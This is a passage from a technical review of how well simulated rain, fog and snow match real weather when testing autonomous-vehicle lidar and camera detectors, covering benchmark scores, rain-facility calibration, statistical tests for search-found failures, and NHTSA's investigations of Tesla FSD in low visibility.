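For snow, Hahner and colleagues used 3,916 snowy frames from the same dataset. They had no snowfall rates for these frames, so they counted the points that a snow filter would remove from a box 10 m long in front of the car. The 1,404 frames with at least 80 such points formed the heavy-snow set. They applied simulated snow to every tenth training scan and averaged each result over three training runs.

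The scores below are lower than those for fog partly because this test required a closer overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

| Detector | Clear weather | Heavy snow, trained on clear scans | With LISA snow | With Hahner snow | With Hahner snow and wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
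| Part-A² | 42.8 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 37.5 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

Heavy snow lowered the detectors' scores by five to seven points, and training with the snow model recovered between 0.8 and 2.1 of them. Training with LISA's simulated snow made five of the seven detectors worse than training on clear scans alone. PointPillars lost the most, 2.2 points.

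Realism may explain only part of the gains from training with simulated snow. Training with the fog model did not help most detectors in heavy snow, and four of them got worse, so not every kind of artificial damage is useful, which counts in favour of the snow model. But five of the seven detectors trained with simulated snow also improved on clear scenes. For CenterPoint, Part-A², SECOND and PointPillars, the clear-weather gain was 48% to 83% of the gain in heavy snow, so much of the benefit for these four probably came from more varied training data.

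When Hahner and colleagues used the wet-ground model alone, all seven detectors improved by 0.3 to 0.8 points in heavy snow. Adding it to the snow model helped three detectors and harmed four. These results do not show that simulating wet ground matters much for car detection.

### Pairs of real and simulated corruption

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure the gap between simulated and real disturbances directly. They drove a car with a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two radars for about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, and recorded snow, fog, tunnels and strong light. They also applied existing sets of simulated corruptions to clear recordings. They trained detectors on clear data and tested them on both the real and the simulated disturbances.

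The table shows the scores for cars of medium difficulty. The lidar detector was PointPillars and the camera detector was SMOKE, which estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single image. RoboDepth alters only images.

| Sensor | Weather | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | Robo3D | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | light snow | 54.1 | 25.6 | 33.2 | 15.1 | – |
| Lidar | moderate snow | 58.2 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 18.6 | – |
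| Lidar | fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 | – |
| Camera | light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 23.1 |
| Camera | moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Camera | fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 38.8 | 30.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the score for real recordings. No lidar simulation of snow or fog met this standard, and all of them scored lower than the real recordings. The camera simulations met it only in light snow. In fog, even the closest camera simulation scored nearly three times as high as the real recordings.

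The repeated numbers in the table suggest another reading of the lidar result, which seems to show that the simulators greatly overstate snow and fog. Robo3D is a collection of lidar corruptions, so the 38.8 that the camera detector scored on its images in every condition is presumably the score on unchanged clear images. The lidar detector scored exactly 33.2 with MultiCorrupt in light snow, moderate snow and strong light, and with Robo3D in strong light, so 33.2 is probably its score on unchanged clear scans.

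If so, the lidar detector scored more than 20 points higher in real snow than in clear weather. Snow cannot explain that gain, so the snowy recordings must have contained cars that were easier to detect, perhaps because they were nearer or less hidden. This difference between the recordings outweighs any error in the simulated snow, which makes the lidar rows weak evidence on whether the simulators overstate the effect of weather.

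The camera rows are more informative. Some of the recordings that were easy for the lidar detector were very hard for the camera detector. The camera detector scored 38.8 in clear weather. Real fog lowered its score by about 31 points, while simulated fog lowered it by 8 to 16, leaving out Robo3D. Real moderate snow lowered it by about 30 points, and simulated moderate snow by 16 to 23. Differences between the scenes may explain some of the gap, but the simulators probably understate the effect of fog and moderate snow on a camera. Wang and colleagues point out that real sensors also collect frost, water droplets and snow, and that real cars may have snow on them. The standard simulations leave out these effects.

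They also trained PointPillars on simulated data only. It scored 37.1 in real light snow and 39.9 in real moderate snow, 17 and 18 points below the detector trained on clear scans. Hahner and colleagues, who mixed a small share of simulated snow into a larger clear dataset, got a different result. The figures need some caution because the same set of results appears to contain a copying error. Wang and colleagues report that real and simulated fog gave identical accuracy in this experiment, but the scores listed for real fog for the lidar and both radars match, to the second decimal, the simulated-fog scores from the experiment with clear training data.

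### Fog in photographs

Mohamed and Huang tested the camera half of Clear2Fog on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog. They trained Faster R-CNN, a standard image detector, on three versions of about 270,000 Waymo images: clear, with fog at a visibility of 150 m, and with fog at a mixture of visibilities from 50 to 300 m. They ran each version with three random seeds. The detector scored 6.5 out of 100 after training on clear images, 6.3 with the single fog density and 5.9 with the mixture.

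The detector trained on clear images lost noticeable accuracy in simulated fog but scored highest in real fog. Training on Multifog KITTI, an earlier set of synthetic foggy images, also gave no advantage over training on clear images. All these scores are low partly because the test images came from other places and another camera, so they do not isolate the effect of fog. Even so, accuracy in simulated fog was a poor guide to accuracy in real fog.

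Mohamed and Huang then pretrained the detector on simulated images before training it on real foggy ones. Without the simulated images, the detector scored 25.5. Pretraining on Waymo fog images gave scores of 24.5 or 24.9 at the default learning rate (how much the network changes at each training step) and 25.7 or 26.1 at ten times that rate. Pretraining on Multifog KITTI at the higher rate gave a slightly better score of 26.7, although volunteers had found its images much less realistic than Clear2Fog's.

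The best gain, 1.2 points, is small and uncertain. Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, which favours the winning setting. They also report no detector trained first on clear Waymo images and then on real fog, so the gain may come from training on more streets and cars. They did not compare Clear2Fog's lidar fog with real scans.

### What a search would do with the errors

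Simulators reproduce some effects of real weather. LISA thins out the lidar points on distant objects, as real rain does, and the fog model of Hahner and colleagues puts false points where real fog puts them. Whether simulators get the size of the effects right is much less certain. LISA probably overstated the loss in the Waymo test, although heavier simulated rain and leftover boxes may explain much of the difference. Camera simulators probably understate fog. Simulators mostly leave out spray, snow on other cars, and droplets and frost on a lens.

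Delecki and colleagues tested PointPillars in rain simulated with LISA at rates up to 40 mm/h, so their results would be affected if LISA overstates the loss caused by rain. When Kilic and colleagues tested the same detector on the KITTI dataset, LISA's rain cut its score from 74.8 to 29.2, while PV-RCNN's score fell only from 79.4 to 56.3. They attribute the difference to the way PointPillars groups points into columns, since a few missing points can empty a column. There is no matching test of PointPillars in real rain. The search found a failure in 51% of scenes in heavy rain, and this share may therefore be too high. The comparison with random search is less affected, because both methods used the same simulated rain.

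A simulator that reproduces the detector's average score in real weather can still mislead a search for failures, because the search reports extreme cases. Suppose one simulated scan in 10,000 contains an artefact that real rain never produces, such as a car that loses all the points on one side, and the artefact always makes the detector fail. This would barely change the average precision over thousands of scenes. But a search with 2,000 runs of 40 scans each covers 80,000 scans, so it would hit the artefact about eight times by chance. A guided search would return to it, and if the disturbance model gave it a high likelihood, it could become the reported failure.

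When a simulator understates or omits a weather effect, the search can miss real failures. A search over simulated camera fog may find no failure because the fog is too mild, and no search can find a failure caused by droplets that its simulator cannot produce. Missed failures are harder to catch than false ones, which engineers can examine and discard.

The comparison that Kilic and colleagues asked for would reveal both errors by showing, for each car, which points the weather removed and which it added. It requires recording the same scene with and without the weather. This is rarely possible in natural rain on a public road, but it can be done on a test track with sprinklers, although the drops are artificial.

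## Tests with real sensors in artificial rain and on a physical vehicle

In a rain or fog facility, a tester can record the same target with the water off and then on, and the difference between the two recordings is the effect of the water. Because the water and the sensor are real, the tester doesn't have to assume how drops scatter light or which of two echoes the sensor reports.

Cerema, a French public agency, runs an indoor chamber 30 m long. *LIBRE*'s chamber had a 200 m track with rain over half of it. An outdoor plant in Austria sprays a strip 100 m long from a height of 10 m, according to Campbell Scientific, which supplied its weather instruments. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* describes a team in South Korea driving a car with lidar along a proving ground where one lane can receive up to 50 mm/h of rain. *REHEARSE*, a dataset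 from the European bad-weather driving project ROADVIEW, uses two sites because Cerema can make heavier rain at short range and the CARISSMA test track in Germany offers lighter rain over a longer distance. The dataset contains targets 10 to 112 m away in clear air, rain and fog, according to *REHEARSE-3D* (2025). This comes close to the paired recordings that Kilic and colleagues asked for, except that the rain is artificial.

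Fog is easier to control than rain. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes how Cerema's nozzles fill the chamber with fog until visibility falls to 10 m. The fog then evaporates until visibility exceeds 300 m, so one run covers a wide range of densities. In *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of many lidars, false points formed a ring around every sensor in fog. The fog model of Hahner and colleagues also puts false points close to the sensor.

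Rain from nozzles can produce unrealistic lidar readings. The lidars in *LIBRE* detected "rain pillars", columns of falling water that looked like solid obstacles, especially when the rain was heavy and uneven. A car could therefore fail a test by braking for a pillar that the sprinklers created.

### The setting and the rain that falls

A facility's rain setting is only a rough guide to the rain it produces. Xia and colleagues cite ROADVIEW's calibration of both sites.

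| Site | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| Cerema | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| Cerema | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| Cerema | 175 | 139 | −21% |

How much of the track the rain covers also matters. *Rain Validation*, ROADVIEW's account of the CARISSMA sprinklers, states that they cover all 112 m of the track at the 10 mm/h setting, but only the first 56 m at 25 mm/h and the first 28 m at 50 mm/h. Suppose a lidar at the start of the track is aimed at an object 50 m away at the 50 mm/h setting. By the extinction rule used earlier, 28 m of rain at the measured 31.2 mm/h leaves 84% of the echo. Natural rain over the full 50 m would weaken the echo equally at about 13 mm/h, so passing this test does not show that a detector can cope with a 50 mm/h downpour.

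Artificial rain is hard to measure. The usual instrument, a disdrometer, records the size and speed of drops as they cross a laser beam. *Rain Validation* calls disdrometer intensity readings unsuitable for artificial rain, and ROADVIEW also collected water for 30 minutes at each point and weighed it. In a Japanese rain hall, a disdrometer measured about 400 mm/h where the operators expected 300, according to *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021). At Cerema, the stated rain rate is an estimate based on the water flow and the floor area.

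### Lidar tests that disagree

More rain should mean fewer points and weaker echoes. Some chamber tests have found exactly that, but others have not.

Montalban, Reymann and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Point Clouds from Automotive Lidars*, tested five lidars at Cerema in rain of up to 120 mm/h. They kept the sensors' covers dry, so the results concern only water in the air. The number of points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier, but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) similarly reports that the number of false points did not always increase with rain intensity between 15 and 55 mm/h.

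Choe, Cho and Chung (2023), in *Performance Verification of Autonomous Driving LiDAR Sensors under Rainfall Conditions in Darkroom*, found that the number of points on a target hardly changed between rainfall rates of 0 and 40 mm/h, while the recorded intensity fell sharply. The results are compatible because the echo from a bright target nearby can lose most of its strength and still exceed the detection threshold.

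Rain reduced the intensity much more than the extinction rule predicts. On the brightest target, 40 mm/h of rain cut the intensity to 69% of its dry value at 10 m and to 17% at 30 m, while the rule predicts 93% and 81%. The lidar's processing may explain part of the gap, since the intensity it records need not be proportional to the light it receives. The darkest target, with a reflectivity of 5%, disappeared beyond 25 m even without rain. LISA's threshold, applied to this sensor's advertised range of 200 m, would keep that target visible to about 47 m.

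Natural rain can also reduce detection more than the rule predicts. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) recorded a fixed outdoor scene over a long period. According to Choe and colleagues, detection of a target 50 m away began to decline at 10 mm/h and almost ceased at 50 mm/h. Under the rule, about two thirds of the light from 50 m still returns in rain of 50 mm/h, and that loss would hide only a target already near the detection threshold. Water on the target or the sensor's cover may have added to the loss.

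Both results suggest that LISA's rain is too mild, whereas the Waymo comparison suggested that it was too harsh. The Waymo test measured detection scores on different streets, while these two tests measured echoes from single targets, so the three results are hard to reconcile without knowing what kind of raindrops fell in each test.

### Why drop size matters

Montalban and colleagues changed nozzles to reach different rain rates, and Xia and colleagues report that they blamed the recovery at 120 mm/h on the resulting changes in drop size and spray pattern. The extinction formula shows how this can happen. If all drops have the same diameter D and fall at the same speed v, it reduces to

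α ≈ 3 × (rain rate) / (D × v),

with everything in metres and seconds. Large drops carry more water for the area they block, and fast drops spend less time in the beam.

| Drops, all at 40 mm/h | Fall speed | α per metre | Power returned from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 4.0 m/s | 0.0083 | 44% |
| 2 mm | 6.5 m/s | 0.0026 | 77% |
| 2 mm, still accelerating | 4.1 m/s | 0.0041 | 67% |

By the same formula, α is 0.0077 for 120 mm/h of 2 mm drops, slightly less than for 40 mm/h of 1 mm drops. A facility that switches to coarser nozzles for its heaviest rain could therefore make a target easier to see.

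The last row of the table applies to low ceilings. Cerema's nozzles are about 2.1 m above the floor, and a 2 mm drop released from rest at that height is falling at only about 4.1 m/s when it passes 1 m above the ground. Sprayed drops start with some speed, but Montalban and colleagues also doubt that they reach a steady falling speed. At the Austrian plant, drops fall 10 m, which is far enough for this not to matter.

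LISA derives drop sizes from the rain rate alone, assuming natural rain. Drop sizes in a chamber differ, so a LISA scan at 50 mm/h and a chamber scan at 50 mm/h represent different rain. A fair comparison would use the drop sizes and speeds measured in the chamber for both the extinction calculation and the simulated beam. It would still leave out the finest spray, because a disdrometer like the one at Cerema cannot detect drops smaller than 0.2 mm.

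A search that varies only the rain rate cannot find a failure that depends on unusually small drops, although drop size also varies in natural rain. A tester could add drop size to the disturbance model and take its probabilities from disdrometer records.

### Rating a path through the rain

Xia and colleagues (2026) developed a way to judge whether artificial rain resembles natural rain, and tested it at a single-lane facility with overhead nozzles. They rated the path a vehicle would take through the rain, because the rain at one point is a poor predictor of the rain a few metres away.

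For comparison, they collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain over a year in Zhengzhou, China. Each sample contains a rain rate and a 32 × 32 table that counts the drops by diameter and speed. They also had 728 sets of sensor recordings from natural rain, with dummies 20 m and 40 m from the sensors.

They then measured the artificial rain at 45 points, five across and nine along, in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long under three nozzles. The facility was on its "drizzle" setting, yet the average rate along the paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Even the lowest rate is well above the limit for light rain. Much of the water fell as small, slow drops, which are less common in natural rain of the same intensity.

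The rating has three parts:

- The realism score compares the table of drops at each point with the average table for natural rain of similar intensity. It lowers the score for kinds of drop that natural rain lacks. A perfect match would score 1.
- The equivalent rain rate is the average rate along the path, with more weight on the realistic points.
- The uncertainty band grows when the rate varies along the path or realism is low. It grows further if a lidar's view of a dummy at 20 m falls outside the range seen in natural rain.

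| Path | Average rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Xia and colleagues prefer paths IV and VI, which have the narrowest bands and lidar readings closest to those in natural rain. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than in natural rain. Paths II and III, nearest the centre of the spray, have the heaviest rain and the least realistic drops.

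The preference for path VI needs some caution because Xia and colleagues calculated its rain by interpolating between paths IV and V, which lie on either side of it. Its average rate is exactly halfway between theirs. Averaging two uneven paths smooths out their peaks, so part of path VI's steadiness comes from the interpolation. The lidar readings on path VI, however, were measured.

A score of 0.43 or 0.46 is also far from a match. These scores are the best compromises among six paths at one facility on one setting, and Xia and colleagues offer the method for ranking paths but set no pass mark. Their rain rates come from a disdrometer, and *Rain Validation* treats that instrument's intensity readings as unreliable in artificial rain. The map covers at most 7.2 m of the 20 m between the lidar and the dummy.

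The natural-rain records stop at 20 mm/h, so they could help check the lighter rain that Delecki and colleagues used in their search (5 to 15 mm/h), but not the 20 to 40 mm/h rain that caused failures in half of their scenes.

### A stop sign in simulation and on the road

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines a large simulation with a few runs in a real vehicle. The team, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested only cameras. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), and five object detectors look for the sign in each image. The team averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The car passes if the average reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and then stays at or above 0.75. The car needs that distance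 to stop comfortably on a dry road.

This standard is strict enough to fail the car when four detectors are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, because the average is then 0.72. However, it is lenient in simulated rain, where the team kept the dry-road stopping distance even though it had calculated that a car at this speed needs about 51 m to stop on a wet road.

The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four scenes: a clear view, two positions of a parked ambulance that partly hides the sign, and a fire engine behind it. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. Vassilev and colleagues write that the detectors did well in a significant portion of the scenarios.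 They also describe in detail eight scenarios where the detectors did badly, five of which show how the causes combine.

| Sign | Weather and light | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence is reliably high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | rain, fog and cloud at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered contrast, texture and colour | clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
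| Altered contrast, texture and colour | sun low ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered contrast, texture and colour | dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance alone made the detectors fail, and bad weather at night worsened the result by only another 2 m or so. Detection of the altered sign also failed in perfect weather. Confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car came closer, then rose and fell again, and the low sun made little difference. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the low-sun scenario to severe glare, but they set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where it could not shine into the camera, and elsewhere describe the same setting as night.

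They acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified and that its cameras show no motion blur. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, so some errors may come from the simulator's unfamiliar look.

In the real-world test, a person drove a test vehicle towards a stop sign twice, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph, while another person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the detectors' confidence was high from 28 m away. At about 10 m, their average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered at about 7 m, when the car was just outside its 6 m stopping distance. At 25 mph, confidence was close to zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of about 19 m, and it reached 0.75 only at 13 m.

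These runs confirm that a partly hidden sign can cause late detection and sudden loss of confidence outside the simulator. They do not test the weather results, because Vassilev and colleagues report no fog, rain, low sun or altered sign in either run. They also do not show an effect of speed. Each detector judges single images, so speed could affect it only through blur, and a small change in where the person stood might explain the difference between the runs. The dip at 10 mph lasted perhaps one or two seconds, and software that tracks signs it has already detected could have ignored it. Two runs are too few to support Vassilev and colleagues' conclusion that the simulated findings accurately reflect robustness in the real world.

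### Replaying a failure found by search

Vassilev and colleagues tried every combination of their settings and suggest a guided search as future work because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Xia and colleagues did not start from a search either. Delecki and colleagues report no test of their rain failures with a real lidar, and Julian and colleagues left trials with a real aircraft for later. The FADE team's repeats on a small vehicle come closest to a replay, but they included no rain or fog.

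Replaying one of PAST's failures would be difficult even in a good facility, because the search sets the position of every simulated drop and no nozzle can reproduce that. A tester could reproduce the rain rate, the drop sizes and the positions of the vehicles, and count how often the software fails. In the simulator, the failures that random search missed probably had a chance below 1 in 670 per run. If the real chance were 1 in 670, a tester would need about 2,000 runs of 20 seconds each, or 11 hours of steady rain, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

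## Whether a failure found by search is a genuine triggering condition

A search such as PAST returns a failure as a list of random seeds, which fix the position of every drop in every frame, and those exact positions will never recur on a real road. A triggering condition is a state of the road scene that an engineer can describe, such as a dark van 50 m ahead in rain of 40 mm/h. The seeds may produce one instance of such a condition, or the failure may be an artifact of the simulator.

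Five tests help to tell the two apart:

- Measured weather: the disturbance lies within what instruments have recorded in natural weather.
- Redraws: the failure recurs when the simulator draws new drops at the same rain rate.
- Hazardous action: the error makes the vehicle do something dangerous.
- Independent check: the failure appears in another simulator or with a real sensor.
- Named cause: the tester can say in words what caused the failure, and removing that cause removes the failure.

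### Weather within the records

A simulated rain disturbance must at least have a rain rate that occurs in nature. The tester should also check the drop sizes, how fast the rate changes and how long the effect on the sensor lasts. In the earlier example of a car with 200 lidar points, the disturbance in the most likely failure left the first two frames untouched, which a real shower would not do.

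Xia and colleagues distinguish direct checks, which compare simulated conditions with measurements of real ones, from indirect checks, which compare a system's behavior in simulation and in reality. In one indirect check they describe, the same planning and control software drove in CARLA and on real roads, and the researchers correlated the steering angle, sideways error and other signals between the two. They also cite the principle that the gap between simulation and reality only has to be small enough for the task. For a lidar detector, simulated rain with slightly wrong drop sizes may be good enough if it reduces the number of points on a car as much as natural rain does.

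A failure that occurs only in rare weather, such as rain of 100 mm/h, can still be genuine because such weather occurs. The rarity matters only when the tester decides which failures to repair first.

### Fifty-nine redraws

To test whether a failure recurs, the tester keeps the scene and the rain rate, discards the seeds that the search chose, and runs the scene again with new random ones. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is

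(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So if the true failure rate were 5% or higher, 59 clean runs would happen less than one time in 20. A tester who sees 59 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit.

Tighter limits require many more runs. The times below are based on the speeds reported earlier for random search on recorded scenes and for TransFuser in CARLA, and on 20 seconds of rain per run for a sprinkler facility.

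| Failure rate ruled out | Clean redraws needed | Recorded scenes | TransFuser in CARLA | Sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 minutes | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 9 minutes | 25 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90 minutes | 10 days | 17 hours |

Fifty-nine clean redraws show that the rain rate alone seldom causes the failure, so the particular arrangement of drops must have mattered. They do not show that the software is safe in that rain, because the limit is loose and applies to only one scene, one rain rate and one disturbance model. If every stretch of road were like the tested scene, a failure rate of 5% per 20 seconds would mean a failure about every seven minutes.

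If 12 of the 59 redraws fail, the failure rate is about 20%, and probably between 12% and 32%. The positions of the drops matter little in that case, so "rain of 40 mm/h in this scene" is a fair description of the condition. A single failure in 59 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 7.8% and is harder to interpret, so the tester needs more runs.

Delecki and colleagues do not report redrawing the failures that PAST found, but their random search provides much the same test. At least 32 of PAST's 63 heavy-rain failures come from scenes where 2,000 random runs found no failures, so these 32 would probably not recur if redrawn.

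That inference depends on whether each run kept one rain rate or changed it from frame to frame, which is unclear. If each run kept one rate, about 667 of the 2,000 runs had 40 mm/h, and the failure rate in that rain is probably below 1 in 220. If the rate changed in every frame, hardly any run had steady heavy rain, so the random search provides no evidence about that condition. Redrawing each of the 63 failures 59 times at a fixed rain rate would settle this. It would take 3,717 runs, or under two hours on the hardware that needed eight days for the search.

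The redraws must also match how long a disturbance lasts. A drop on a lens should get a new position at the start of each run and stay there until the run ends, or the failure may seem to vanish.

### What the vehicle does with the error

A lost track or a wrong prediction becomes a hazard only through its effect on the vehicle's motion. The tester therefore has to run the scene in closed loop, once with the perception error and once with perfect perception, to see whether the error causes a collision. Needless braking is harder to judge than a collision.

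The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated safety risk was low, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The braking generally did not take the cars out of their lanes or create a significant risk of rear-end collisions. Complaints had also fallen after software updates, from about 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

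Whether a false cut-in causes a collision depends largely on how long the car brakes. Suppose two cars travel at 14 m/s, 14 m apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the first car. If the first car brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second because of a false cut-in, the gap shrinks by about 4.5 m. If the error lasts until the first car has stopped, the second driver needs 37 m to stop and has only 30 m, so the cars collide.

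PAST's false cut-in may or may not be a genuine triggering condition, because a recorded drive does not show how long a planner would have acted on it.

### Checking elsewhere and naming the cause

Running the failure in a second simulator can reveal whether it is an artefact of the first. For example, LISA's detection threshold can delete weak points even at a rain rate of zero, and a model that traces rays to individual drops would not have that fault. But two simulators that use the same extinction law and drop sizes will share any errors in them, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a test with a real sensor in real or artificial rain.

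A failure that disappears when the tester redraws the disturbances may still have a cause that an engineer can identify. For example, a lamp post could hide the same points that PAST removed from the front of the car whose box turned around. To test this cause, the tester can hide the front of the car, redraw everything else 59 times, and then repeat the runs with the front visible. If the box turns around in most of the runs with the front hidden and in none of the others, the hidden front is the cause.

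A condition with several parts needs more comparisons. For the dark van in the rain, the tester changes the paint, the distance and the rain rate one at a time to see which changes make the failure disappear. Julian and colleagues did something similar when they replayed their attack from different points along the taxiway and traced the failure to the gaps between the centreline dashes. But every replay included the artificial pixel changes, so the gaps may be only part of the cause.

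### Four searches and the five tests

The four studies in the table were mostly designed to show that a search could find failures at all, and none was designed to pass all these tests.

| Test | PAST, lidar in rain | Aircraft taxiing by camera | Emergency braking for a pedestrian | Braking with a learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured weather | partly: natural rain rates, but unchecked sequences | no: a verifier chose the pixel changes | weather presets, with no apparent effect on detection | no weather in the model |
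| Redraws | none reported; about half of the heavy-rain failures would probably vanish | random pixel changes caused no failure | probably recurs, since the settings stay fixed during a run | would almost never recur, at a crash rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Hazardous action | not observable on recorded drives | yes: the aircraft leaves the taxiway | yes: the car hits the pedestrian | yes: the car crashes into the one ahead |
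| Independent check | none | none | none | none |
| Named cause | partly: missing points at the front of one car | partly: gaps in the centreline, together with artificial changes | partly: a 10 m detection range, or a wrong decision to drive on | no: repeated misses at close range, for unknown reasons |

PAST used physically modeled weather but could not observe a crash. The other three observed crashes or a taxiway departure, but none modeled weather physically. A closed-loop simulator with LISA's rain would do both, but its runs would take much longer.

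The failure in the emergency-braking study by Karunakaran and colleagues is the most convincing as a genuine triggering condition, although it has nothing to do with weather and anyone could have predicted it from a detection range of 10 m. The failure in the braking study by Innes and Ramamoorthy is less predictable but also less convincing, because an engineer could not look for "20 misses in a row" on a road.

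The row for independent checks is empty throughout, and the FADE team's repeats on a small vehicle remain the closest thing to one.

### Failures from disturbances that never occur

Some testers would drop the measured-weather test. They can argue that a detector's weakness is the same however it is found, and that artificial disturbances often reveal it sooner. The aircraft study supports them, because Marabou's artificial patterns drew attention to the gaps between the centreline dashes.

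Training results also support them to some extent. The PV-RCNN detector improved more in real rain after training on the greatly exaggerated Goodin rain simulation than after training on any more realistic one.

The rule used to judge whether a failure is realistic may be wrong. A rain model that treats each lidar point as independent gives practically no probability to losing a whole block of the points on a car, but mud on the sensor's cover does this. A tester who discarded every failure that the model rated as practically impossible would also discard failures caused by mud.

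Delecki and colleagues take the other side, discounting the disturbances from their adversarial baseline as unlikely in the real world. The reply to the argument for artificial disturbances builds on this point. Enough searching will usually turn up some pattern that fools a large network, so finding one reveals little, and time spent repairing it is lost to other repairs.

Repairing a detector by retraining it can also make it worse, as training on rain simulated with the same Goodin model did to Part-A². A detector that learns to report a car from a few lidar points may also report cars that are not there.

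The risk that a repair removes is roughly the product of three quantities: the share of driving time spent in the condition, the number of failures per hour in that condition, and the chance that a failure leads to a crash. In an invented example, a car spends one hour in 1,000 in very heavy rain and fails once an hour there, and one failure in 1,000 ends in a crash, which gives one crash per million hours of driving. If the car spends 50 hours in 1,000 in drizzle and fails there once every ten hours, with the same chance of a crash per failure, drizzle leads to five times as many crashes. A pattern of pixels that no weather produces takes up no driving time, so repairing that failure removes no risk on the road unless an attacker makes the pattern.

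Testers can settle much of this dispute by looking for a natural counterpart before repairing anything, such as the lamp post for the turned box or worn edge lines for the aircraft. This takes a few hours in a simulator. If the natural version also causes the failure, it no longer matters how the failure was found. If several natural versions don't cause it, repairing the artificial failure can wait, but the team should keep a record of it in case a later crash looks similar.

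### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Failures on public roads need no realism check. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires driver supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

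NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage, on 18 March 2026. By then it covered nine crashes, still with one death, and about 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which kept the earlier title, also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 the concern was that the system might not react properly to reduced visibility. The concern now is that the system fails to detect when its cameras have degraded and to warn the driver in time.

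In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the same kind of error as missing the van in the invented example. But none of the four searches in the table tested whether the software could detect that its perception had degraded.

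Tesla began work on an update to its detection of degraded visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 the company said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the updated detection or which cars had it. The agency said it would examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

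On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several would supply what a tester needs to describe a triggering condition:

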